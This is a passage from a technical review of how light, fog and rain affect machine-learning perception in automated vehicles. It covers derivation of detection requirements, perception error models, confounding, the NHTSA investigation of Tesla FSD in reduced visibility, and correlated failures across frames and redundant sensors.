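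If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, it fails to confirm the sign when at least seven of the 12 outputs are misses:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12.

This equals the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves some margin. So the network may miss one in ten images, even though the system may miss only one sign in 5,000. Pai concedes that successive images aren't independent, and argues that the formula is suitable for setting the requirement but not for verifying that the system meets it. The analysis also leaves out false alarms, which makes the requirements too lenient.

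Pai doesn't distinguish between kinds of light, but the formula shows how much they could matter. Suppose the network misses 8% of images in daylight and 28% at dusk, and a tenth of taxi operations take place at dusk. The average is 10%, which meets the requirement, but the failure probability is about 0.001% in daylight and 2.7% at dusk. Overall, it is 0.27%, which is 13 times the budget. A requirement for each image is therefore safe only if the network meets it in every kind of light.

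To check the requirement, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to lie from the true one. For a tolerance of ε and a probability δ of exceeding it, the number of test images must be at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) and δ = 0.001, the inequality gives 26,393 as the number of independent images needed in a representative sample. Pai calls this number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution.

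Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed a more general safeguard, which was to use a generalisation error bound in the hazard analysis instead of the measured error. Such a bound is typically the error on the training data plus a term that depends on the data and the complexity of the model. The true error lies below this sum with a stated probability. They acknowledged that for deep networks such bounds still differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude. If a bound is 100 times the measured error, a network that errs in 1% of cases gets a bound of 100%, which is useless in a fault tree.

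Kaindl and Kramer also suggested treating the operating situation like temperature in hardware, where a component's failure probability varies with temperature. A fault tree could then use one failure probability for daylight and another for twilight, whether or not these come from a generalisation error bound.

### Finding out what performance is sufficient

Pai can calculate the requirement with one formula because the system only counts detections. When a vehicle keeps manoeuvring in response to what it perceives, engineers have to simulate the vehicle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) did this in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* for a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can avoid them. They looked for combinations of detection probability and field of view that keep the probability of a near mid-air collision below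 a threshold.

The chance of detection falls with distance, because a distant aircraft covers fewer pixels. Katz and colleagues describe it with a straight line,

P(r) = y₀ − (y₀ / x₀) r,

for distances r from 200 to 1,000 m, and set it to zero elsewhere. Here y₀ is the height at which the line starts and x₀ the distance at which it would reach zero. With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000 m, the system detects an aircraft 500 m away with a probability of 75%. With x₀ = 1,000 m, it does so with 50%. They place the line below the measured detection probabilities, so the simulated system performs worse than the real one.

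They calculated reference results with 10,000 simulated encounters for each of 3,528 combinations, more than 35 million in total. Their faster method chooses the next combination to simulate based on the results so far. It also uses the results for each combination to estimate the risk of neighbouring ones, because similar performance usually leads to similar risk. It accepts a combination only if the failure probability is below the threshold with 95% confidence. On a simpler problem, in which a controller balances a pendulum, it found most of the safe combinations with 500 simulations instead of 4.4 million.

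The threshold for aircraft was a near collision in 30% of simulated encounters, so the study demonstrates a method and doesn't set a requirement for real flights. It also didn't vary light or visibility. A team could add them by measuring x₀ and y₀ at several visibilities and checking which results are still safe combinations. The operational design domain would then end at the visibility where the vehicle becomes unsafe, instead of at an arbitrary loss of accuracy.

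### Simulating mistakes instead of images

Testing a car's decisions at dusk in a simulator normally requires images realistic enough to cause the same detection errors as real ones. A perception error model makes such images unnecessary. It takes the true positions of objects from the simulator and introduces errors before passing them to the driving software, for instance by removing a pedestrian or shifting a car by a metre. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed such models because simulating the physics of sensors takes too much computing power to test the full driving software in real time.

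*CoPEM* (2022) models errors for each condition c with a detection model d_c, which determines whether the system detects an object, and a distribution p_c, which describes the errors in properties such as position. In its example, the conditions are areas around the vehicle, and the area in front has a higher detection rate and smaller errors than an area farther away.

The same structure can include light. Suppose field tests at 5 lux give a detection probability of 60% for pedestrians 30 to 50 m away. In each simulated frame, the model removes such a pedestrian with a probability of 40%, and the driving software reacts to the remaining objects. If 30 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a collision, the estimated probability of failure on demand is 0.3%. This converts per-frame detection rates into a failure probability per encounter. But removing the pedestrian independently in each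 frame would make long gaps in detection too rare, so a realistic model also has to describe how long misses last.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) developed a general procedure for building these models from data. They evaluated it with Apollo, an open-source driving program, and nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, then simulated vehicles with a camera, LiDAR or both. They report that these tests exposed limitations in the usual measures of perception quality, which supports the argument that such measures don't show how errors affect safety.

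### Original errors and errors passed on

Perception usually has several stages, and an error in one may or may not cause an error in the next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish primary errors, which arise within a stage, from propagated errors, which a bad input causes. A detector makes a primary error if it misses a car in a clear image, and a propagated error if it misses the car because the camera delivered a noisy image. Engineers need to know which kind they have, because improving the detector may do little about errors that begin in the camera. But an error log usually records only when each error occurred, not which kind it was.

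The model estimates the difference from the timing. In the form that Pan and colleagues used for their numerical test, the error rate of a stage at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ exp(−β(t − tⱼ)),

where λ₀ is the constant rate of primary errors and the sum covers all errors in the previous stage at earlier times tⱼ. Each of these causes α further errors on average, and β determines how quickly the effect fades. The test had λ₀ = 0.5, two earlier modules that each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and α = 0.3. The average rate is therefore 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and about a fifth of the errors are propagated. From the times alone, the standard version of the method recovered λ₀ as 0.48 and α as 0.29 to 0.30.

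A more realistic test used a driving simulator in which a 2-D and a 3-D detector send their detections to a stage that locates objects on the road. Detection errors were injected at rates based on published tests in bad weather.

| Detector | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-D | 0% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 3-D | 0% | 25% | 50% | 60% |

Each run lasted 200 seconds, and the model had to predict the number of errors in the last 20 seconds from the first 180. It predicted about as well as simpler models that ignore propagation when the weather stayed the same throughout, and much more accurately than those models when bad weather came and went.

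The comparison's design favours the new model. Bad weather lasted from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200, so it covered 80 of the 180 seconds used for fitting but all of the 20 seconds to be predicted. A constant-rate model averages over both kinds of weather, so if no errors occur in clear weather, it predicts only 44% of the errors in the final period. A separate constant rate for each kind of weather might close much of this gap without modelling propagation, but Pan and colleagues didn't test one. "Fog" in this simulation is only a higher rate of injected errors, so the results don't show how real fog affects either detector. The new model also assumes that parallel modules make errors independently once the weather is known.

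### Errors in the matrix and in the vehicle model

Critics can object that any mistake in the description of the component's errors or in the model of the vehicle carries over into all these results. A vehicle that drives well is seldom near the edge, so there may be few images for estimating the row of the matrix that matters most. Suppose the 40% of false "centred" reports in the example comes from 8 errors in 20 dark images. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 19% to 64%. Although the calculation is exact for a given matrix, the failure probability over four dark steps could be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

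The states and conditions are also coarse. For TaxiNet, an aircraft 1.7 m from the line and one 4.7 m away on the same side fall in the same distance band. Watson and colleagues assume that the network's output probabilities depend only on the state and the light, so they give these two aircraft the same error probabilities. They leave gradual changes in conditions to future work, so a single "dark" matrix would have to cover both twilight and night. They advise taking their high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" and expect lower ones from more accurate models.

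Supporters of this view can reply that leaving out the vehicle model still requires assumptions about the vehicle. Anyone who counts every missed frame as a failure assumes that the car can never recover from a miss, and anyone who relies on average accuracy assumes that all errors matter equally. Engineers can examine an explicit model and rerun it with pessimistic figures, such as 64% instead of 40% in the example. Comparisons between bright and dark results are also less sensitive to a flawed vehicle model than the absolute figures, because the same flaw affects both results.

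This defence is strongest when a team wants to know which errors to fix first or which conditions to exclude. It is weaker when the team wants the failure probability itself, because Watson and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all tested their methods on models or in simulations, and none compared a predicted failure probability with the failures of a real vehicle. A manufacturer that wants to claim a failure probability for dusk still has to test the complete car at dusk.

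## Whether a dependence measured in tests holds in real use

All four views use test results to predict what a component will do on the road. These predictions can fail if artificial darkness or fog affects the component differently from real darkness or fog. They can also fail if other things change along with the light and weather, or if conditions have a different effect together than they do separately.

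### Dimmed images and a real dusk

In *Worsening Perception* (2021), Fursa, Fandi and colleagues compared dimming images in software with the fading of real daylight. Most of them were at Oxford Brookes University, whose racing team's cone detector was described earlier. They used an older detector, YOLOv3-tiny, which the team had trained on daylight images of cones. They recorded laps of a track in good light and again at intervals as it got dark, then labelled every cone by hand.

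| Real light | Images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bright but overcast | 224 | 0.793 |
| Late afternoon | 221 | 0.639 |
| Sunset | 206 | 0.273 |
| Dusk | 213 | 0.043 |
| Night | 104 | 0.010 |

The late-afternoon and "night" images were taken only 20 minutes apart on a winter's day. The sun sinks by at most 5 degrees in that time. If it was still above the horizon in the late-afternoon images, the "night" images were taken during civil twilight, when a clear sky still gives at least 2 lux, so the detector had become useless well before astronomical night.

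Fursa and colleagues then darkened the good-light images in steps, on a scale where 0 leaves an image unchanged and 1 turns it black. They did the same with images from a simulated copy of the track, and looked for the setting at which the detector's score matched its score in each real lighting condition. With the simulated images, the detector scored 0.273, the same as at real sunset, at a setting of 0.78, which leaves 22% of the brightness.

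Fursa and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as approximately exponential. In an exponential decline, accuracy falls by the same proportion at each equal step, but successive rows of the table show 81%, 43%, 16% and 23% of the previous row's accuracy. The steps between rows may be unequal. They ordered the recordings by time and give no lux values, so their results can't be turned into a curve of accuracy against illuminance.

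They argue that the software that uses the detector's output receives only a list of detected objects, so a darkened image doesn't have to look real as long as it causes the same errors as real darkness. Work on rain supports the view that an image's appearance is a poor guide to its effect on detection. *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (Brophy, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which almost all programs for removing rain from images made object detection worse, although the best of these programs produce images that look excellent to people.

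However, matching one score is weak evidence that the detector makes the same errors on darkened images as it does in real darkness. Almost any damage to an image, if strong enough, will lower the score to 0.273. The scores agree at sunset because the setting was chosen to make them agree, so testing the method would require a second evening or another track, with the setting unchanged. The errors may also fall on different objects. Suppose a component detects 78% of pedestrians at a real dusk and 78% in darkened copies of the same scenes. If the two sets of misses were independent, the results would still agree in 0.78² + 0.22², or 66%, of the scenes. Only agreement well above 66% would show that darkening makes the component miss the same pedestrians, as well as the same number of them.

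In the darkest conditions, objects had visibly sharper edges in the simulated images than in the real ones. Fursa and colleagues say that blur and the camera's automatic changes of sensitivity may need to be modelled separately. Scores were also lower on simulated images in good conditions, at 0.715 against 0.793 on real ones. Since the gap stayed at about 7 or 8 percentage points, Fursa and colleagues suggest using simulated results as a lower bound on real ones, but acknowledge that the bound means little once the real score is near zero.

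The dimming setting doesn't apply to other detectors either. The detectors that Pettersen and Zhu tested kept their confidence scores under far stronger darkening than 0.78, although confidence is a different measure from average precision. Training may explain part of the difference. Preliminary work suggested that dark training images could improve the cone detector, but it remained unusable in the darkest set. A team that wants to express dimming in lux therefore has to calibrate it against real evenings with its own camera and detector, and check the calibration after retraining.

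Fursa and colleagues also tested water droplets on the lens. Real droplets, sprayed on by hand, lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.587 in the heaviest case, far less than dusk did. The team imitated them with the fog effect of a common image library, with its blur switched off, because the circles it draws resemble drops. An effect called "fog" in such a library may therefore model something else better than it models fog, and its name is no evidence that it affects a detector as real fog does.

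### What changes along with the light or the weather

At dusk there is less light, but there is also evening traffic, low sun and headlamps. If pedestrians also tend to be farther away in the night recordings, comparing day with night mixes the effect of darkness with that of distance, which statisticians call confounding. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be.

| Pedestrian's distance | Encounters by day | Missed by day | Encounters at night | Missed at night |
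|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 m | 800 | 8 (1%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Over 25 m | 200 | 20 (10%) | 700 | 140 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) | 1,000 | 146 (14.6%) |

The component's miss rate for pedestrians is five times as high at night as by day, but at either distance darkness only doubles it. With the daytime mix of distances, the night miss rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. Darkness alone therefore accounts for 2.8 of the 11.8 percentage points between day and night. The other nine come from the greater distances at night, where darkness also raises the miss rate by more.

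The figure to use depends on what a team wants to predict. If the recordings come from the roads where the car will operate, 14.6% is the right estimate of its miss rate at night, whatever the cause. That estimate would be far too high for a town street where most pedestrians are close. Better lamps would not cut the rate to 2.8%, because even perfect lighting would leave 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%.

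Confounding can also hide an effect. Brophy and colleagues tested seven detectors on daytime BDD images, 2,903 labelled as rainy and 27,365 as dry. They expected rain to impair detection but found no systematic loss. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 0.39 in dry weather and 0.38 in rain, and that of a medium-sized YOLOv8 was 0.311 in dry weather and 0.313 in rain.

The results were less reassuring when broken down by the objects' size in the image. For large objects, one detector, RTMDet, fell from 0.512 to 0.448 on a stricter version of the score that rewards accurately placed boxes. Medium-sized objects generally became easier to detect, and small ones slightly harder. Large objects are often the near ones, which leave the car least time to brake, so the average can stay the same while detection gets worse for the objects that matter most.

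Brophy and colleagues suggest that rain sometimes helps because it makes objects stand out, though they call this explanation speculative. They measured less detail and less variation in the background of rainy images, while the objects kept their detail. The rainy images may also show different scenes from the dry ones. People put up umbrellas or hoods, drivers leave different gaps, and the collection contains no rainy and dry pictures of the same place. Separating the results by object size removes one such difference but leaves the others.

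BDD's "rain" label is vague. Brophy and colleagues point out that it includes drizzle, heavy rain, drops on the windscreen and streets on which the rain appears to have stopped. If most of the images show mild conditions, an average over them is weak evidence about performance in a downpour. They also excluded night images, because the camera can't keep the picture equally bright in low light. Their finding is good evidence that light rain by day does little harm to these detectors on average, but it doesn't justify setting the failure probability for "rain" equal to that for "dry".

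Changes in the car can coincide with changes in the weather too. *Meets Expectations*, a 2026 conference paper by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of a lens that wears while the season turns towards better weather. Suppose that between January and June, scratches raise the share of missed pedestrians from 2% to 3% in dry weather and from 10% to 15% in rain. If a quarter of encounters take place in rain in January and a twelfth in June, the car misses 4% overall in both months, and the monthly record shows no change. When January's weather returns, the share rises to 6%.

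To detect such wear, Borth and colleagues compare the performance they observe with the performance expected in the current conditions. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link carries probabilities. Rain, fog and lens scratches affect the contrast of the image, and contrast and noise affect the detector. The researchers can use the network to infer the likely causes of a low detection rate. In one example, they enter a low detection rate, acceptable rain and no severe scratching, and specify that the detector normally works at a contrast of 20 or more on a scale of 100. They calculate that more than 53% of the input falls short of the expected signal-to-noise ratio, which suggests a problem in the lens or the signal processing.

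In real use, the car has no record of how many pedestrians it should have detected. If it detects four where eight to ten were expected, the shortfall may be chance, or a parked van may have hidden the rest. Among other remedies, Borth and colleagues propose working backwards from later detections. If the car detects a pedestrian at 10 m, it can check whether it should already have done so at 20 m. This gives a detection rate for each distance without human labels, but it leaves out everyone whom the camera never detects. If 81 of 100 pedestrians are detected at 20 m and ten are never detected, the calculated rate is 81 / 90 = 90%, while the true rate is 81%. A fault that makes some people invisible to the camera at every distance would therefore not show up in the calculated rates.

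Borth and colleagues describe calibrating the network with experiments in the driving simulator CARLA and with Virtual KITTI 2, a collection of computer-generated driving scenes. The expected detection rates therefore depend on how well those images match reality. If simulated rain reduces detection less than real rain does, a sound camera will appear faulty in real rain. If it reduces detection more, the network will attribute misses caused by a worn lens to the weather. Borth and colleagues show how to separate the effects of weather from those of a faulty camera, but not whether the separation works on a real fleet.

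### Why separate curves for light and fog don't add up

A team that has measured one curve for darkness and another for fog might multiply the two detection probabilities to predict a foggy dusk. An invented detector shows how badly this can go wrong. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the pedestrian differs from the background, as in the earlier calculation with 100 m visibility and a pedestrian 50 m away, and suppose that the detection probability is

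p = 1 / (1 + exp(−8(log₁₀z − 0.6))).

| Conditions | z | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bright and clear | 100 | about 1 in 73,000 |
| Bright, with fog | 22 | 0.26% |
| Dark and clear | 10 | 3.9% |
| Dark, with fog | 2.2 | 89% |

Multiplying the separate detection probabilities for fog and darkness gives 99.74% × 96.1% = 95.8%, or about 4% of pedestrians missed. The true figure in this example is 89%. Either condition alone leaves the component some contrast or light to spare, but the two together leave neither.

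The effects of fog and darkness do add up in this example if they are measured on the logarithm of the odds of detection. This value is 11.2 in clear daylight, 5.9 in fog and 3.2 in the dark, so in fog at night it is 5.9 + 3.2 − 11.2 = −2.1, which corresponds to 11% detected. But the calculation depends on the value for clear daylight, where the component works best and misses only 1 pedestrian in 73,000. A team would need hundreds of thousands of encounters to measure so low a rate. Suppose that parked vans and similar obstacles cause one miss in 1,000 in clear daylight and the team takes this as its baseline. The baseline value is then 6.9. With the values for fog and darkness unchanged, the sum is 5.9 + 3.2 − 6.9 = +2.2, and the team predicts that the component will detect 90% of pedestrians on a foggy night instead of 11%.

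Real fog at night also scatters the car's own headlamp beams, which neither separate test covers. There is little direct evidence on combinations. Fursa and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Chan and others concluded that testing sources of noise one at a time was insufficient, since perception deteriorated drastically when several were combined. That study concerned LiDAR, so it supports the general point more than any figure for cameras. The stop-sign simulations described earlier did combine weather with obstacles, and there the ambulance alone caused most of the delay. Interactions can therefore be small or large, so a team has to measure the combinations its car will meet.

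### What whole-vehicle results can show

Tests and crash records of complete cars avoid some of these problems, because the light, the camera and the brakes are real. In a track test of automatic pedestrian braking, a car drives towards a dummy by day and again after dark, and the tester records whether it stops. If the car stops by day but hits the dummy at night, darkness has affected the vehicle as a whole, but the cause could be the detector, the headlamps, or a braking rule that waits for more certainty before acting. A successful stop doesn't prove that the camera detected the dummy, because a radar may have detected it instead.

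Crash studies cover real traffic but allow less control. Researchers usually compare cars that have the automatic braking system with similar cars that don't. Suppose that, over the same distance, the equipped cars have 60 pedestrian crashes for every 100 among the others in daylight, and 95 for every 100 on unlit roads. The system then prevents 40% of pedestrian crashes in daylight and 5% on unlit roads. Poor perception in the dark would explain the difference, but so would higher speeds on unlit roads, where even a timely detection may leave too little room to stop. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how fast the car was going and when the system detected the pedestrian, which police reports rarely contain.

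The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers the first phase, from October 2024 to March 2026, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

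The alleged defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras can no longer be relied on. This system is a simple form of the running reliability estimate described earlier, and the investigation is the clearest evidence from public roads that such an estimate can fail in the conditions it is meant for. The investigation provides less evidence about how often the perception component itself fails, because a car whose perception performed badly in fog would not have this defect if it always warned its driver in time.

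Estimating a failure probability from the nine crashes would require knowing how often the cars came up behind a slower vehicle in poor visibility and how often drivers corrected the system's misses. Suppose there were 100,000 such encounters. Nine crashes would imply 900 misses (0.9% of encounters) if drivers corrected 99% of misses, but only 90 (0.09%) if they corrected 90%. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. Software changes also make forecasting harder. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes.

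In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the information missing from the crash count. It asked for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the severity of each condition where known. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver, and how far the cars have driven each month in each driving mode.

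Even complete answers would not show how many kilometres were driven in fog, because the mileage is not divided by weather. The letter also defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlamps may deal with darkness and wipers with ordinary rain. The investigation therefore concerns glare, fog, smoke and dust more than the gradual loss of light at dusk.

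NHTSA has not found a defect so far. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its 24 answers, including the details of the crashes and of Tesla's own tests. The detection distances were still due on the original date of 12 August, though Tesla may ask for its answers to stay confidential. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. It also reported that a Tesla had hit a patrol car that month at a closed section of motorway in California. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that its cameras were impaired.

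### Paired recordings and predictions made in advance

A better test would record the same scenes in different conditions, with a lux meter at the pedestrian dummy, a visibility sensor beside the road and a log of the camera's exposure settings. Perfect pairs are impossible outdoors because, as Brophy and colleagues note, the illumination changes between two recordings even when nothing in the scene moves. At dusk, testers want to measure that change, and for fog, they can record the clear scene both before and after. Facilities with artificial rain or fog offer more control, but Fursa and colleagues describe them as expensive and not open to everyone.

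Suppose a team records 200 scenes in daylight and again at 5 lux. The component detects the dummy in both versions of 150 scenes, only by day in 30, only at 5 lux in six, and in neither version of 14. Detection falls from 90% to 78%. The fall of 12 percentage points has a standard error of

√(30 + 6 − (30 − 6)² / 200) / 200 = 2.9 percentage points,

against 3.6 for two unrelated sets of 200 scenes with the same results. More importantly, the dummy's distance and clothing can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both versions. To measure how light and fog interact, the team needs four versions of each scene: bright and clear, dark and clear, bright and foggy, and dark and foggy. If it also renders the four versions in a simulator, it can check scene by scene whether the simulated component misses the same dummies.

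Such recordings would still come from places the team chose. To test whether the results hold in real use, the team could publish its predicted miss rate for each condition before the winter, then count the encounters in each condition as they occur. The expected number of misses is then Σ nᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the published rate for condition i and nᵢ is the number of encounters in that condition.

| Measured light | Published miss rate | Encounters over the winter | Expected misses |
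|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30 lux | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 3–10 lux | 5% | 600 | 30 |
| 1–3 lux | 20% | 150 | 30 |

If the encounters are independent, the predicted total of 80 misses has a standard deviation of about 8.5, so a count of 140 would show that the measured dependence had not held. An unusually dark winter could not explain the excess, because the calculation uses the actual number of encounters in each light. The team should also compare predicted and observed misses in each row, because too many in one can offset too few in another. It has to find the misses with a second sensor or by having people review the recordings, since the component's own log omits the pedestrians it never detected. It must also keep the software unchanged until spring or publish a new prediction with each update.

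## Whether errors are independent across frames and sensors

The winter forecast of 80 misses has a standard deviation of about 8.5 only if the encounters are independent, meaning that a miss in one doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Engineers make the same assumption when they multiply miss probabilities across the frames of one encounter or across two sensors. A component with a given accuracy can almost never fail or can fail many times an hour, depending on whether the assumption holds.

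### Ten frames of one pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian is in view for ten frames, the component has a 0.3 probability of missing them in each frame, and a single detection is enough for the car to brake. If the misses are independent, the component misses the pedestrian in all ten frames with probability 0.3¹⁰, or in about 6 in a million encounters. If it instead detects 7 in 10 pedestrians in every frame and the rest in none, its miss rate per frame is still 0.3, but it misses 3 in 10 pedestrians completely.

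Real components fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the overall share of missed frames is 0.3, and after one missed frame the next is also missed with probability r. The probability of missing all ten frames is then 0.3 × r⁹.

| r | Average run of misses | Pedestrians missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (independent) | 1.4 frames | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.06% |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 4.0% |
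| 0.9 | 10 frames | 11.6% |
| 1 (fully persistent) | the whole encounter | 30% |

At 30 frames a second, the next image shows the same coat in the same light against almost the same background, so r is likely to be high. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) makes this argument for trackers, the programs that link detections over time. Lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a sensor detects it. For example, a distant black car absorbs the LiDAR's laser pulses.

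A tracker that assumes independence can therefore discard a real object. Suppose it assigns a 99.9% probability to a car being ahead and a 90% probability to the sensor detecting that car in any given frame. Each miss divides the odds that the car exists by ten, so after three consecutive misses the probability is about 50%. If the tracker instead uses a 90% probability that one miss follows another, the probability that the car exists is still almost 99%. The paper proposes adding such a "detectability" to the tracker's estimates for each object.

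In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* found that collisions depended much more on how long the gaps between detections lasted than on the share of frames with a detection. The following car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as the gaps were short.

A failure criterion can account for dependence between frames. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) treats a missed area of the image as persistent if the detector misses it in at least 10 of 15 successive frames. Fifteen frames last half a second at 30 frames a second, which the paper takes as the critical reaction time. If the probability of a miss is 0.3 per frame, the criterion is met in 0.37% of half-second periods when misses are independent, and in 30% when the detector misses the area in either all 15 frames or none.

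The simplest remedy is to treat each encounter, not each frame, as one demand. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which reads temperatures, pressures and flow rates at regular intervals. Whether the software fails depends on values stored from earlier readings as well as on the current one. If testers record one result per encounter, that result already includes the effect of any dependence between frames.

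Counting encounters instead of frames gives far fewer trials. Suppose a component makes no error in 3,000 frames. If we treat the frames as independent trials, the upper confidence bound on the error probability per frame is 0.1%. But if each encounter lasts 150 frames, the test contains only 20 encounters, and the upper bound on the failure probability per encounter is 14%.

### From 99.16% accuracy to failures per hour

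Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, tried to find a failure rate for each part of an automated car. They work at Fraunhofer EMI, a German research institute. For perception they used a published test of a pedestrian detector that combines a camera with LiDAR. It reached an accuracy of 99.16% over 8,000 frames, which last 267 seconds at 30 frames a second. They converted this accuracy A and duration t into a failure rate with the formula

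λ = −ln(A) / t = −ln(0.9916) / (267 s) = 0.114 per hour,

or about one failure in nine hours.

The formula is correct if A is the probability of running for the whole time t without a failure. If 99.16% of a batch of lamps still work after 267 seconds, it gives the failure rate of the lamps. The result is meaningless if A is the share of correct frames. An error rate of 0.84% over 8,000 frames means about 67 wrong frames, so the detector did not run for 267 seconds without an error. At 30 frames per second, the error rate is 0.0084 × 30 × 3,600, or about 907 errors per hour, which is 8,000 times the published rate.

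The published rate also depends on how long the test lasted. If the detector had reached the same accuracy over 80,000 frames, the formula would give 0.0114 failures per hour. It would give 911 for a single frame, which is close to the count of wrong frames.

Neither 0.114 nor 907 is a rate of dangerous failures. If a dangerous failure means at least 10 wrong frames out of 15, its rate depends on how the wrong frames are grouped. If they are independent, it happens less than once in a trillion hours. If the 67 wrong frames form a single run of just over two seconds, it happens once in 267 seconds, or 13.5 times an hour. If they form six separate runs of about 11 frames, it happens 81 times an hour. The accuracy is 99.16% in all three cases, and none of these rates accounts for whether anyone was close enough for an error to matter.

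Richter and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because professional equipment would make fewer errors. Better equipment might lower the error rate, but it wouldn't correct the conversion. They also list 1,229 disengagements that Californian companies attributed to perception in the 2021 reports, and give the rate as 0.00373 per hour, about a thirtieth of 0.114. This comparison doesn't confirm either figure, because most disengagements depend on a driver's decision and the hourly rate is based on an assumed average speed of 20 km/h.

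Richter and colleagues' figure for weather is too low for driving in bad weather, because it is averaged over all driving, including in good weather. Weather contributed to 22% of the 5,376,000 crashes in the United States in 2015. They multiply the number of weather-related crashes by an average speed of 97 km/h and divide by the 4.89 trillion kilometres driven that year, which gives 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a tenth of driving takes place in bad weather, the rate there is ten times as high, at 2.35 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

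Even the corrected figure would count crashes of ordinary cars with human drivers, many of which would have happened in good weather too. Isolating the effect of weather requires comparing crash rates in good and bad weather. If 22% of crashes occur in the 10% of driving done in bad weather, and the other 78% in the remaining 90%, the crash rate is about 2.5 times as high in bad weather. That ratio reflects how weather affects roads and drivers and doesn't measure how often a camera fails in fog.

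### Two sensors with the same weaknesses

A second sensor can catch what the first one misses, but multiplying their overall miss probabilities gives the chance that both miss only if their misses are independent. The invented figures below show the result for two sensors whose miss probabilities match in each condition and whose misses are independent within each condition.

| Condition | Share of demands | Each sensor misses | Both miss |
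|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Foggy day | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Clear night | 25% | 8% | 0.64% |
| Foggy night | 3% | 20% | 4% |
| All demands | 100% | 2.71% | 0.28% |

Squaring the average miss rate of 2.71% gives 0.073%, about a quarter of the true 0.28% rate at which both sensors miss. The sensors do not influence each other, but both miss more often at night and in fog. When one misses, the car is probably driving in those conditions, so the other is more likely to miss too.

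Software engineers worked out this effect in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let θ(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on input x. If p is the average of θ over actual use and σ² is its variance, two randomly chosen versions both fail with probability

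E[θ²] = p² + σ².

The versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In the sensor example, p² is 0.07% and σ² is 0.21%, so three quarters of the joint misses come from variation in difficulty. A low average difficulty does not make the failures independent if difficulty still varies between inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much ignoring this variation would underestimate the number of versions a system needs. Because hardly any data existed, they assumed a hypothetical set of difficulties in which almost all inputs cause no failures, a few cause up to 10% of versions to fail, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. To keep its failure probability below one in a billion, a system that follows the majority of its versions would need five versions if they failed independently, but seventeen if they shared these difficulties.

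Adding versions makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half of the versions fail. The detector in the earlier example missed 89% of pedestrians when fog and darkness occurred together. If three sensors each had that miss probability and erred independently in these conditions, their majority vote would miss a pedestrian in 97% of cases.

The figure of 0.28% is itself too low if difficulty varies within a condition. Suppose that on clear nights a quarter of pedestrians wear dark clothing, and that each sensor misses 29% of them and 1% of the others. Each sensor still misses 8% of pedestrians on clear nights, but the share that both miss rises from 0.64% to 2.1%. Over all demands, that share rises from 0.28% to 0.65%.

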